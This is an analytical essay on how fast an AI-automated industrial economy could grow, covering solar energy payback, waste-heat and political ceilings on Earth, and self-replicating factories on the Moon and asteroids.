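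The amount people invest at the start has surprisingly little effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a simplified version of the model, investors put 13% of national output into automated industry every year, and the economy doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Most of the growth comes from the new industry reinvesting its own output, so investing 1/130 as much delays the doubling by only about seven years. One determined group could therefore start an industrial explosion without the support of the whole economy, if nobody stopped it.

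### Old methods that suit cheap robots

Today's factories save labour because labour is expensive. A steel mill with five workers and a lot of machinery makes sense at American wages. If robots cost 8% as much as people, a mill with fifty robots and less machinery could be better, because it would need less equipment for each tonne of steel. Mills in 1947 also used more labour and less machinery. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017.

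Robots also don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. And in an economy that doubles every year, it would be better to build cheap machines that wear out sooner than to use extra steel to make them last 30 years. The economy would grow about a billionfold in that time, so a machine's contribution would be negligible for nearly all of its life.

Combining these changes gives Binder growth rates of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing what only people need, which alone gives 0.88 a year. The rate rises to 1.12 if he also uses older methods for the goods that are easiest to compare across decades, such as electricity and metals. The higher figures rely on weaker evidence. For example, the AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could cut the amount of equipment, and no measurements support its estimates.

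Better management adds little to output. American factories at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory, and only a third of that gap comes from things AI could fix, so Forethought's assumption that better-run organisations would triple output looks much too high.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If industry doubles every year and new equipment takes six months to start working, then by the delay equation from the Mercury calculation, making the equipment ten times as productive raises the growth rate less than fourfold. The doubling time falls to three months, rather than the five weeks that a tenfold rise in the growth rate would give. Doubling in weeks requires much faster construction as well as better machines.

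### The limit set by energy

Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and burning enough coal and gas to replace it would greatly damage the climate. He therefore considers how fast an economy could grow on solar power, which depends on solar power's energy payback time.

Suppose a power system takes T days to produce the energy it took to build. If it spends all its output on building more of itself, it adds 1/T of its own capacity each day. Its growth rate therefore can't exceed

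r = 1/T

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to produce enough energy to make another panel. So the number of panels can't grow by more than 10% a day, or double in less than about a week. Any economy that runs on these panels faces the same limit, however good its other machines are.

With present methods, American solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it, including the equipment behind it. That alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. Ignoring delays, switching from fossil fuels to solar lowers the maximum growth rate of the whole automated economy from 1.15 a year to 0.48, which raises the minimum doubling time from seven months to 17.

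Much of the material in today's solar panels is there to protect them outdoors for 25 years. Binder's alternative, designed to last one year, is a plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light strongly, turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Each square metre weighs 100 grams, averages 40 watts over day and night, and takes about 4 megajoules to make, which it would generate in a little over a day.

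The payback time rises to 10.4 days when the system includes iron-air batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Cables, towers and converters account for almost two-thirds of that time. If the factories were next to the panels, the payback time would be 4.3 days.

These figures leave out the energy needed to build the factories. Normally this hardly matters, because a factory's output over several decades is so large. But if everything doubles every two weeks, the average factory is less than three weeks old and has made very little. An aluminium smelter has to run for 16 days before the energy in its aluminium matches the energy that went into the smelter, and a plant for power electronics has to run for 151. Adding up all the steps gives a payback time that rises with the growth rate, where r is now measured per day:

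T = 10.4 + 154r

Setting r equal to 1/T gives 154r² + 10.4r = 1, so r is 0.054 per day and the system can double in 13 days at best. Delays in making materials and building factories raise this to 16 days, or to 23 days for a version without batteries that runs only in daylight. Either slow transport between factories or equipping them as heavily as today's factories could raise it to about a month.

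So energy doesn't rule out doubling every two or three weeks, but the design is only a calculation. Nobody makes these perovskite cells on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has to last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Some of the rarer elements would also run short after a few doublings unless engineers found substitutes.

### The industries that might not keep up

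Even with a power system that can double in 16 days, other industries would limit how fast the economy could double. If energy were free and every other industry kept its present methods, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 a year to about 1.5, which means doubling every five and a half months. The other industries would also have to speed up about tenfold to keep up with the solar film.

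Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could. He is less sure about transport machinery, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are much harder to calculate from physics. Even the solar design assumes that trucks and other vehicles recover the energy used to build them 19 times as fast as American trucking does now, mostly by running around the clock.

Chips look like the hardest case. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, tying up materials and energy that could have grown almost 50-fold elsewhere in an economy that doubled every 16 days. If AI shortened the process to 30 days, they could still have grown nearly fourfold in that time.

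In a discussion of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the main obstacle might be doubling production of the most advanced chips even once a year, because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chipmaking uses too small a share of the economy's equipment to hold back growth, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail. His argument is convincing for yearly doublings, since a small industry can build far ahead of demand, but much less so for doublings in weeks. Another reader suggested getting around this by expanding production of older kinds of chips that don't need the most advanced printing machines.

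Smaller equipment might also help. One engineer commented on the third part of the series that many processes run five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size. He estimated that miniature machine shops could double in about five weeks, and could use part of their capacity to make full-sized goods. But he noted that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way.

The case for anything faster comes mainly from biology. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought prefers the animals as a guide, because they have brains and can do more complicated things, and concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The animals show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But flies grow on food that other organisms have already made, while industry has to start from rock, and no animal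 makes steel or chips. On the other hand, Forethought points out that engineers can accept a loss now for a later gain, which evolution can't do.

Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it long distances would still need batteries and cables, so it would take weeks to double too. If it could use power where and when it was generated, only the thickness of the panels would limit its growth, and energy production might double in several days.

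| Doubling time | What doubles | Technology assumed |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 years, then 2 | American electricity output | 2017 methods with full automation, starting from today's mix of industries |
| 26 months | Whole economy | 2017 methods with construction delays, and nearly half of the possible reinvestment consumed |
| 17 months | Whole economy | Today's solar power in place of fossil fuels, no construction delays |
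| 14 months | Whole economy | 2017 methods with construction delays, everything reinvested |
| About 1 year | Robots | Today's factories and robots, run by AI |
| 4 to 8 months | Whole economy | Existing and older methods, adapted to cheap robot labour |
| 5 weeks | Miniature machine shops | Equipment at a fifth of normal size |
| 16 to 23 days | Solar power and the factories that build it | Plastic-film panels that last a year, not yet made on a large scale |
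| Several days | Energy production | Nanotechnology that needs no long-distance transport or transmission |

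## Where growth on Earth would stop

If industry on Earth doubled every year or faster, it would soon reach Earth's ceiling, the level at which heat, land, materials or law stop its growth. The world now uses about 19 terawatts of power. Physical limits would probably allow that to double seven to ten times, but voters and governments might stop growth after two or three doublings.

### Land, sunlight and fuel

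The plastic solar film that Binder designed for fast growth averages 40 watts per square metre. If robots covered all the world's land with it, including every farm, forest and city, it would supply about 6 petawatts (6,000 terawatts), a little over eight doublings of present use. Covering only deserts, which make up about a third of the land, would supply 2 petawatts, fewer than seven doublings.

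The oceans are more than twice as large as the land, and most of their area belongs to no country. Covering the whole planet with film, floated on platforms at sea, might bring the total to 20 petawatts, or ten doublings, if the platforms survived storms. The 5% of Earth's sunlight that Forethought allots to robots would be about 9 petawatts, or nine doublings, and Shulman's upper figure of 10% would allow nearly ten. These estimates are close when counted in doublings because a tenfold difference in energy is only 3.3 doublings.

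Fuel could get around the shortage of land, but only if fusion works. According to figures collected in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), the remaining coal, oil and gas would last about 1,000 years at today's rate of energy use, but only about four years after that rate had doubled eight times. The known uranium would meet present energy demand for only nine years in today's reactors. The deuterium in seawater could fuel fusion reactors for 100 million years even after eight doublings, and heat would stop growth long before that fuel ran out.

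### How waste heat adds up

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Sunlight delivers about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, day and night. Earth reflects 30% of this and absorbs the other 240 watts. If industry adds new heat, the planet warms until it radiates that away too.

Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would be 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1.2 petawatts in total. Present energy use adds only 0.04 watts per square metre (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*), compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have emitted. Six doublings of energy use would bring waste heat close to that greenhouse effect, and a seventh would take it past the roughly 4 watts per square metre that come from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

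Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × ((1 + Q/240)^(1/4) − 1)

where T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, and Q is the new heat in watts per square metre. This is Balbi and Lingam's formula with figures for Earth filled in. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. For 4 watts it gives 1.2°C, whereas climate scientists usually expect about 3°C from doubled carbon dioxide. The last column of the table multiplies the formula's result by 2.5 to allow for this.

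| Doublings above present use | Power | New heat per square metre | Warming by the formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 petawatts | 2.4 watts | 0.7°C | 1.8°C |
| 7 | 2.4 petawatts | 4.8 watts | 1.4°C | 3.6°C |
| 8 | 4.9 petawatts | 9.5 watts | 2.8°C | 7°C |
| 9 | 9.7 petawatts | 19 watts | 5.6°C | 14°C |
| 10 | 19 petawatts | 38 watts | 11°C | 27°C |

The adjustment is crude, especially in the last two rows. This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. The oceans would take years to heat up, so industry that doubled every few months could pass a dangerous level well before the full warming occurred.

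The table applies to fusion, fission and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up in atoms or underground. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that Earth already absorbs. Sunlight that falls on dark ground turns into heat at once, while sunlight that falls on a panel can run a machine first and turn into heat afterwards. The panel warms the planet only if it is darker than whatever it covers. For P watts of solar power, Balbi and Lingam put the new heat at

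Q = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects and Aₛ the share that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would add 30% as much heat as the power they supplied, which leaves room for about 1.7 more doublings than fusion would.

That is a best case, because the formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. Binder's film delivers 40 watts from about 200 watts of sunlight. If it reflects 5% of the light and covers desert sand that reflected 35%, it absorbs 60 watts more than the sand did, so it adds 60 watts of heat to supply 40 watts of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 100 watts to supply the same 40, so the film is still better, though not by a large margin. Over the sea, which is nearly as dark as the panels, the film would add almost no heat. Nine or ten doublings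 are therefore plausible only if most of the panels float or cover dark ground, or if people make other surfaces more reflective to compensate.

### How much warming would stop growth

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, assume that growth stops when the world is 7°C warmer than before industrialisation. At about that point, some regions would become so hot and humid that people could no longer cool themselves by sweating. In their model, waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth causes 1.14°C of warming. If climate policy works, greenhouse gases cause 2°C of the 7°C, which leaves room for about 7.6 petawatts of waste heat. If it doesn't, they cause 5°C, which leaves room for about 3.1 petawatts. Reaching these limits would take between seven and nine doublings of today's energy use.

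They calculate that world GDP could reach 7,003 times its 2017 level in the first case and 1,784 times in the second. These figures depend on GDP continuing to grow faster than energy use, as it did from 1960 to 2015, and an economy made up mostly of robots building other robots might not follow that trend. The limits in watts are more reliable, but the model includes almost no climate feedbacks. If the model's climate warmed as much as climate scientists expect, the ceiling would be a little less than half as high.

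Balbi and Lingam consider two other thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse around the world, and at about 42°C Earth would begin to lose its water to space. By their formula, heat from fuel would reach the first threshold after about nine doublings and the second after twelve. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for Blue Origin, set the limit at the boiling point of water, which is more than 14 doublings away in their model. The model ignores the natural greenhouse effect, and including it would bring boiling about one doubling closer. No government would knowingly let growth go on that long, so this physical limit is a poor guide to when growth would end.

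Most of these works treat waste heat as a problem for later centuries. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on Murphy's blog, assumes that energy use grows tenfold every hundred years, so eight doublings would take about 240 years. If energy use doubled every year, the same growth would take eight years, and waste heat would become a problem within the lifetimes of the people who built the first robot factories.

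Engineers could raise the limit somewhat by blocking sunlight. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that mirrors weighing about 10 million tonnes could block 2% of it, which would allow roughly one more doubling in the case with 5°C of greenhouse warming. But the mirrors would weigh more than 800 times as much as all the active satellites now in orbit, so building them would already require a substantial industry in space. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would be easier to deploy, but their effects would be harder to predict.

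### Sending the heat elsewhere

Beaming solar power to the ground from space wouldn't help, because the energy would still turn into heat on Earth. The machines that use it would have to be in space too. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests starting with industries that need a lot of computing or energy and produce information, since they don't have to be near their customers. People who wanted to keep the oceans free of solar platforms could move such industries off Earth before heat forced them to.

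Waste heat would be a strong reason to move computing into space, because a satellite can radiate its heat there and send down only data. It would also be a reason to move factories whose products stay in space, but it would give people little reason to move factories that supply heavy goods to the ground. A kilogram of steel that falls from low orbit releases about 30 megajoules as it slows down, more than twice the 13 megajoules that Binder estimates are needed to make it. Importing steel from orbit would therefore heat the Earth more than making it on the ground.

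### Metals

Binder also compares the materials in his solar power system with the world's known reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably work today. The table shows how much power the system could supply before each element ran short.

| Element | Power when reserves run out | Doublings above present use |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 terawatts | 1.7 |
| Iodine | 70 terawatts | 1.9 |
| Tin | 490 terawatts | 4.7 |
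| Nickel | 540 terawatts | 4.8 |
| Copper | 1,100 terawatts | 5.9 |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, after fewer than two doublings, but engineers could probably work around both shortages. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, although extracting it would cost more. Only the light-absorbing layer of the solar panels needs caesium, and Binder thinks other designs could do without the element. Silicon panels would need neither caesium nor iodine, but they take much more energy to make, so industry would grow more slowly.

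Copper may be harder to replace because the system uses so much of it. By Binder's figures, copper would run out before panels covered 30% of the land, even if miners could extract all known copper, including deposits that aren't worth mining today. Yet he writes that copper would become a problem only once panels covered most of the land. Aluminium already carries most long-distance power and could replace copper in many other cables, though they would have to be thicker.

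The figures also leave out the metal in robots, vehicles and factories. Because the film lasts only a year, industry would have to recycle nearly all of its materials every year just to stay the same size. On shortages, Shulman argues that miners have so far kept up with demand by improving their methods and digging poorer ores, and that cheap energy would let them continue. Metals seem more likely to slow growth, or force a change of design, than to determine where growth stops.

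### Room for computing

Computing could grow much more than total energy use, because chips use so little of the world's energy today. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold (nearly 17 doublings) with energy captured on Earth. Capturing the Sun's entire output would allow it to grow roughly another billion-fold.

Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 50 gigawatts, though that share appears to include all data centers. If chips eventually used nearly all of the 9 petawatts in Forethought's estimate for robots, their power supply would grow about 170,000-fold. The first figure, five orders of magnitude, is therefore reasonable, but it leaves almost no energy for anything else.

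The second figure is roughly the ratio between the Sun's output and all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If heat limited industry on Earth to 5 or 10% of that sunlight, space would offer more than ten orders of magnitude more energy than industry on Earth could use.

Better technology could matter as much as more energy. Forethought thinks software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient and chips about six. These gains don't depend on where the chips are, so a country confined to Earth could have more useful computing than a rival with a far larger power supply in space, as long as its software and chips were far enough ahead. Once both had reached the limits of technology, they would differ only in energy supply, and the rival in space would have an overwhelming advantage.

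Forethought calls these numbers very rough. Its companion note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), warns that its authors are less confident than usual in its methods.

### The limit that people might set

People could stop growth on Earth long before heat or metals did. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that the world could produce 23 to 114 terawatts of renewable energy while leaving enough land for other uses. Even the upper end is fewer than three doublings above present use. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much land people would give up. Hein and Rudelle calculate that, without fusion or power from space, world GDP could grow to between 1.3 and 14 times its 2017 level.

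Climate law could stop growth at a similar point. Three doublings with today's mix of fuels would raise carbon dioxide emissions about eightfold, and governments could not allow that if they kept their climate targets.

Voters have also blocked useful construction before. Shulman says that local building restrictions have raised house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. He thinks nuclear power could have been cheap and far safer than coal, but that regulation made it uncompetitive in most places. Germany and Japan both turned against it. Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggests that a few doublings might make people more cautious, since they would be much richer and have more to lose. At one doubling a year, three would fit within one American presidential term, so voters would have little time to get used to the change.

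A political limit on growth could let industry in space overtake industry on Earth sooner than any physical limit would. Industry in space would need about 25 doublings to catch up if heat stopped growth on Earth after nine, but only 19 if voters stopped it after three. Companies would also still have self-copying robots and customers who wanted more computing, but nowhere on the ground to build.

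Hein and Rudelle point out that a smaller economy on Earth would have less money to invest in space. They cite one plan for a large space economy that would have cost the equivalent of 30% of world GDP in 2000. A smaller budget matters less if a small first factory can copy itself, but somebody still has to develop and launch that factory. The same voters might also object to rockets, and US regulators, who already limit Starship launches, could refuse to allow more.

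Rivalry between countries is the main reason to doubt that a political limit on growth would last. Like Binder, Shulman expects factories to go to places with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. If the Emirates' income grew a hundredfold, voters elsewhere would want the same. He argues that nuclear power was different because France couldn't export cheap electricity everywhere, so its success did little for the rest of the world. Robots built in one country could spread to its trading partners, then to the oceans and into space.

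The military pressure would be stronger still. Every great power either acquired nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them, whereas no country lost the Cold War because it built too few civilian reactors. Shulman expects governments to see automated industry much as they saw nuclear weapons. He still thinks the great powers might agree to slow down if they could reassure one another that nobody would use the pause to get ahead. They would probably have to negotiate before growth took off.

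Waste heat makes such an agreement both more necessary and harder to keep. A country that builds another petawatt of fusion plants gets all the output but suffers only part of the warming. Shulman imagines a system of heat quotas, which governments might divide by population, by past economic output or equally. If the quotas held, they would also fix each country's share of the energy used on Earth. A country that wanted more energy than its rivals would have to buy quotas from others, make better use of its own, or build in space.

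## How fast industry off Earth could double

Building in space lets a country gain on its rivals only if its industry there grows quickly. At first, factories on Earth would make the equipment and rockets would carry it up. This can start at once because the factories already exist, but the size of industry on Earth would limit how much could be built in space. Industry in space could outgrow that limit only if factories there made their own equipment from lunar soil or asteroids, which nobody has yet tried.

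### Growth by rocket

Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 megajoules, about 30 for speed and 3 for height. A real rocket uses far more, because it also has to lift its own fuel. Starship carries roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, about 1,090 tonnes of methane and the rest liquid oxygen. Burning methane releases 50 megajoules per kilogram, so a flight with 150 tonnes of cargo uses about 360 megajoules for each kilogram it delivers.

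Suppose the cargo is solar equipment that generates 100 watts per kilogram, slightly better than the panels on Starlink V3. Each kilogram would produce 33 megajoules in just under four days and 360 megajoules in six weeks. An economy that had to make its methane from solar electricity would need roughly twice as much energy, which would raise the six weeks to about twelve.

Solar farms on the ground today take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them. The same panels in orbit would produce three to five times as much power, so they would recover the energy used to make them in four to six months and the energy used to launch them in another six weeks. That is faster than today's solar farms, if panels for space take no more energy to make. It is slower than Binder's plastic film on the ground, which recovers its energy in about ten days even with batteries and long power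 lines. In orbit, under constant sunlight, that film would generate around 320 watts per square metre. If frames and wiring tripled its weight to 300 grams per square metre, it would recover its launch energy in about four days, provided it could survive the radiation.

These payback times show that energy is a minor obstacle. They don't limit how fast industry in space could grow, because the energy for launches comes from the ground. At 100 watts per kilogram, matching the world's present energy use would take 190 million tonnes of equipment, and launching it would use about six weeks of the world's energy supply. It would take 1.3 million Starship flights, or 127 years at the 10,000 flights a year in Forethought's fast scenario.

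Even if robots could build more rockets, more than half of all new capacity would have to be launched into space for industry there to pass industry on Earth. If industry on Earth doubles every year and always sends a tenth of its new capacity into space, space ends up with a tenth of all capacity, and faster growth doesn't change that share. The share launched might rise above half once growth on the ground stopped, but matching Earth's industry after nine doublings would take nearly 100 billion tonnes of equipment at 100 watts per kilogram, or about 650 million Starship flights.

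### Growing a factory from a seed

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a self-replicating lunar factory from a 1980 NASA summer study. NASA published the full design in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982). A rocket lands a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Five robots spend a year melting soil into paving slabs, while others dig up soil and carry it to chemical plants. Automated workshops turn the extracted metals into parts, and robots assemble them under a growing roof of solar cells. The seed uses about 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

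The team assumed the one-year doubling time and the mass of the seed as trial values, then estimated what equipment would fit them. Freitas and Zachary call the figures crude and offer the design as a proof of principle.

Even a factory that copies itself slowly would eventually outproduce one that can't copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a 100-ton lunar plant that would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the number of plants first doubled every year for ten years, the resulting thousand or so plants would make the cells in six more years.

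*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) starts with a much smaller set of machines that can't copy itself. The set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It builds a second generation that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, because the local alloys are poor. Each later generation is more advanced, until the sixth makes everything it needs. If the machines work at half speed, rockets have to land 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the base ends up weighing 156 tonnes. At full speed, rockets have to land 41 tonnes, but the base could reach 40,000 tonnes.

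After that, Metzger and colleagues expect the industry to triple every year, which means doubling every seven and a half months. Its energy use would pass the world's present energy use about twelve years after the fifth generation.

This speed depends on the printers' output. The first set would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, enough to build a crude successor in a little over nine months. But that assumes each printer deposits 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) recalculates the output with less favourable assumptions.

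| Assumption changed | Parts per year | Time to build a crude successor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 tonnes | 9 months |
| One part in five fails inspection | 19.6 tonnes | 12 months |
| Sunlight 40% of the time, not 70% | 14.0 tonnes | 16 months |
| Printers run at 0.1 kilograms an hour | 4.9 tonnes | 3.9 years |
| All three | 2.2 tonnes | 8.6 years |

In the last case, the base would shrink if its machines wore out in less than eight and a half years. Metzger and colleagues reasonably suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in iron or aluminium, which they think could easily reach a kilogram an hour.

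Two of their other assumptions now look too cautious. They expected people on Earth to control the robots at first, and they relied on a forecast that robots would reach the level of a mouse by 2030 and of a human by 2050. Robots working at a third of the assumed speed would double the mass that rockets had to land, to about 83 tonnes. Robots working three times as fast as assumed, which transformative AI would supply, would cut it to 12 tonnes.

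They also kept the seed small because launches were expensive. The first set uses 64 kilowatts, which would have to double 28 times to match world energy use, compared with sixteen times for the satellites already in orbit. At seven and a half months each, 28 doublings take nearly 18 years. Starting with a thousand sets would save ten doublings, or more than six years, and about 205 Starship flights could deliver them.

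Asteroids are another possible site. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen 2023) simulates a single launch that carries a base station, four robots and several thousand circuit boards. After twelve years there are 3,000 robots, so their number has doubled about every 15 months on average. The robots use asteroid rock to make simple tools like those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The number of robots would stop growing when the circuit boards ran out, unless another shipment arrived.

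| Design | Starting equipment | Supplies from Earth | Doubling time | Who controls the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1980 study | 100 tonnes | None if fully self-sufficient, otherwise perhaps 4–10% of new mass | 1 year, chosen as a trial value | The factory's own computers |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes | 12 to 41 tonnes landed in total, including the first set | About 7.5 months once mature | People on Earth at first, then the robots themselves |
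| Jensen | Base station and 4 robots | Circuit boards, sent with the first launch | About 15 months on average | The robots and their base station |

Recent plans are much larger but less detailed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites a public roadmap in which lunar factories make solar panels and radiators, and each year a mass driver launches AI satellites with a total power of 500 to 1,000 terawatts. At 100 watts per kilogram, each year's satellites would have a mass of 5 to 10 billion tonnes, several times the world's annual steel production.

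### What 95% self-sufficiency costs

Closure is the share of an industrial base's equipment, by mass or by part, that it can make locally. Freitas and Zachary cite studies that estimate closure at 90 to 96% for lunar manufacturing. The rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would include electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A million-tonne base with 95% closure would still have to import 50,000 tonnes to double. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires launching about four kilograms into low Earth orbit, so the imports would take about 1,330 Starship flights.

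If rockets can land L tonnes on the Moon each year, the largest base that can still double in d years is

M = L × d / (1 − c)

where c is the closure. Ten thousand Starship flights a year would land about 375,000 tonnes.

| Closure | Imports to double a million tonnes | Starship flights needed | Largest base that can double in a year with 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 tonnes | 2,670 | 3.75 million tonnes |
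| 95% | 50,000 tonnes | 1,330 | 7.5 million tonnes |
| 99% | 10,000 tonnes | 267 | 37.5 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 27 | 375 million tonnes |

Past this size, the base grows by the same amount each year. At 95% closure, it would add 7.5 million tonnes a year. It would then need another 24 years to reach 190 million tonnes, the mass of the panels needed to match the world's present energy use. With unlimited imports, it would reach that mass in under five years.

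A faster base reaches the limit sooner. If it doubled every month, 10,000 flights a year could support it only up to 625,000 tonnes.

Launch capacity could grow too, but only as fast as factories on Earth can build rockets. A base with incomplete closure would then double no faster than industry on Earth. To overtake Earth, it would need either closure very close to 100% or imports so light that rockets could carry them for many more doublings.

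### Why chips come last

In the first set of machines that Metzger and colleagues describe, electronics weigh 390 of the 7,675 kilograms, or 5%. A base that made everything except electronics would have about 95% closure. Metzger and colleagues want to make 90% of the electronics locally by the third generation, which would raise total closure to 99.5%, and all of them by the sixth. The chips would still come from Earth until the fifth generation.

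Chips are hard to make because a chip factory needs ultrapure chemicals, dust-free rooms and machines that position a silicon wafer to within billionths of a metre. ASML's newest machine for printing chips weighs about 150 tonnes, almost twenty times as much as the whole first set. The third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment just to prepare for the buildings. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) also names semiconductors as one of the main reasons that designs for self-replicating machines are so complex.

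The machines that make chips also contain chips, along with lenses, valves and pumps that need special machines of their own. Ellery explains in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that full closure means making every part and every tool that makes the parts. Under Freitas and Zachary's test, the list of parts eventually ends if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one kind of part not yet on the list. Otherwise, it never ends. Industry on Earth passes this test, but nobody knows how small an industry could be and still pass.

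Importing chips works well for a long time, because they weigh so little. If chips made up 0.1% of a base's mass and everything else were made locally, 10,000 flights a year could keep the base doubling annually until it reached 375 million tonnes. A base that size could compete with Earth's present industry, but not with Earth's industry after several more doublings. Importing chips also leaves the base dependent on whoever supplies them. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns that a factory can make 99% of its mass locally and still depend completely on the last 1%.

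A lunar base could also make do with simpler chips. Metzger and colleagues expect early lunar chips to have fewer transistors than chips from Earth but to be good enough for local machines. Much of the AI could run on Earth and send instructions, but signals would take about two and a half seconds to make the round trip. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that with this delay, a remote operator could correct a continuous movement only about once every 20 seconds, so robots would need enough computing on board to grip things and avoid collisions. A base that exported AI satellites would need far more advanced chips than one that only made solar panels.

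### Sunlight, low gravity and empty land

Steady sunlight is the main physical advantage of space, and orbit offers more of it than the Moon does. A factory in a suitable orbit needs no batteries for the night and no cables to bring power from distant deserts. Most of the Moon is dark for two weeks at a time. Solar panels on high ground near the poles might power a factory 70% of the time, compared with 40% elsewhere. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, that difference changes total growth over all the generations by more than a factor of ten. The middle of the asteroid belt has constant sunlight, but it is only about a seventh as strong as at Earth's orbit.

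Better sunlight in space can't speed up growth more than free energy would. In Binder's model, free energy cuts the doubling time of a solar-powered economy from 17 months to 5.5 months. Better sunlight could therefore make growth at most about three times as fast, and the gain would be smaller if solar power on the ground improved.

Because the Moon's gravity is low, a kilogram needs only 2.8 megajoules to escape it. If a mass driver turned half its electricity into motion, solar equipment producing 100 watts per kilogram would take 16 hours to generate the energy used to launch it, compared with six weeks if Starship launched it from Earth. Once a lunar factory is working, moving its products into orbit would hardly slow it down.

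Builders on the Moon would also avoid the delays over permits and grid connections that could halve the speed of growth on Earth, since no one lives nearby to object to a new smelter. This could be the Moon's most valuable advantage, but the delays on Earth come from law rather than physics, so a government that wanted fast growth could remove them.

### Heat, missing elements and repairs

Getting rid of heat by radiation alone is harder the cooler the equipment must stay. A surface at 1,000 kelvin radiates about 100 times as much heat as one at 40°C, so a smelter could use a small radiator, while workshops, robots and chip factories would need large ones.

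Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, assumes that a 20-tonne lunar factory module needs 2 megawatts. Solar panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram would weigh another 20 tonnes. Radiators based on Forethought's satellite designs would add 6 to 11 tonnes if nearly all the power ended up as heat at about room temperature, and more on the Moon's hot daytime surface. The base would have to copy the panels and radiators along with the factory. Ellery prefers nuclear reactors fueled by lunar thorium. These would work through the night but still need radiators.

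The Moon has plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but very little carbon or nitrogen. Freitas and Zachary measure such shortages with an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil needed to supply one element for a kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element that the plant recovers. Ellery puts carbon at about 100 parts per million of the Moon. If the equipment were 1% carbon and the plant recovered 93% of the carbon in the soil, each kilogram of equipment would require 108 kilograms of soil. Heating that much soil by 900 degrees takes nearly 80 megajoules, several times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel.

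Careful design can avoid much of this. A kilogram of equipment with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would take 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil to make, but a kilogram of the NASA factory, which uses only 18 elements, would take 45. This is why Ellery favours the simplest technology that will work. Plastic is the obvious material to give up. That would rule out Binder's solar film, but panels on the Moon don't need protection from rain or air, so builders could perhaps use thin glass or metal instead.

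Frozen gases near the lunar poles contain carbon and nitrogen, but Metzger and colleagues consider the supply limited and want to move industry to the asteroid belt as soon as possible. The belt has water, carbon and metals, but cargo from Earth would take more than a year to arrive, long enough for a fast-growing industry to double at least once.

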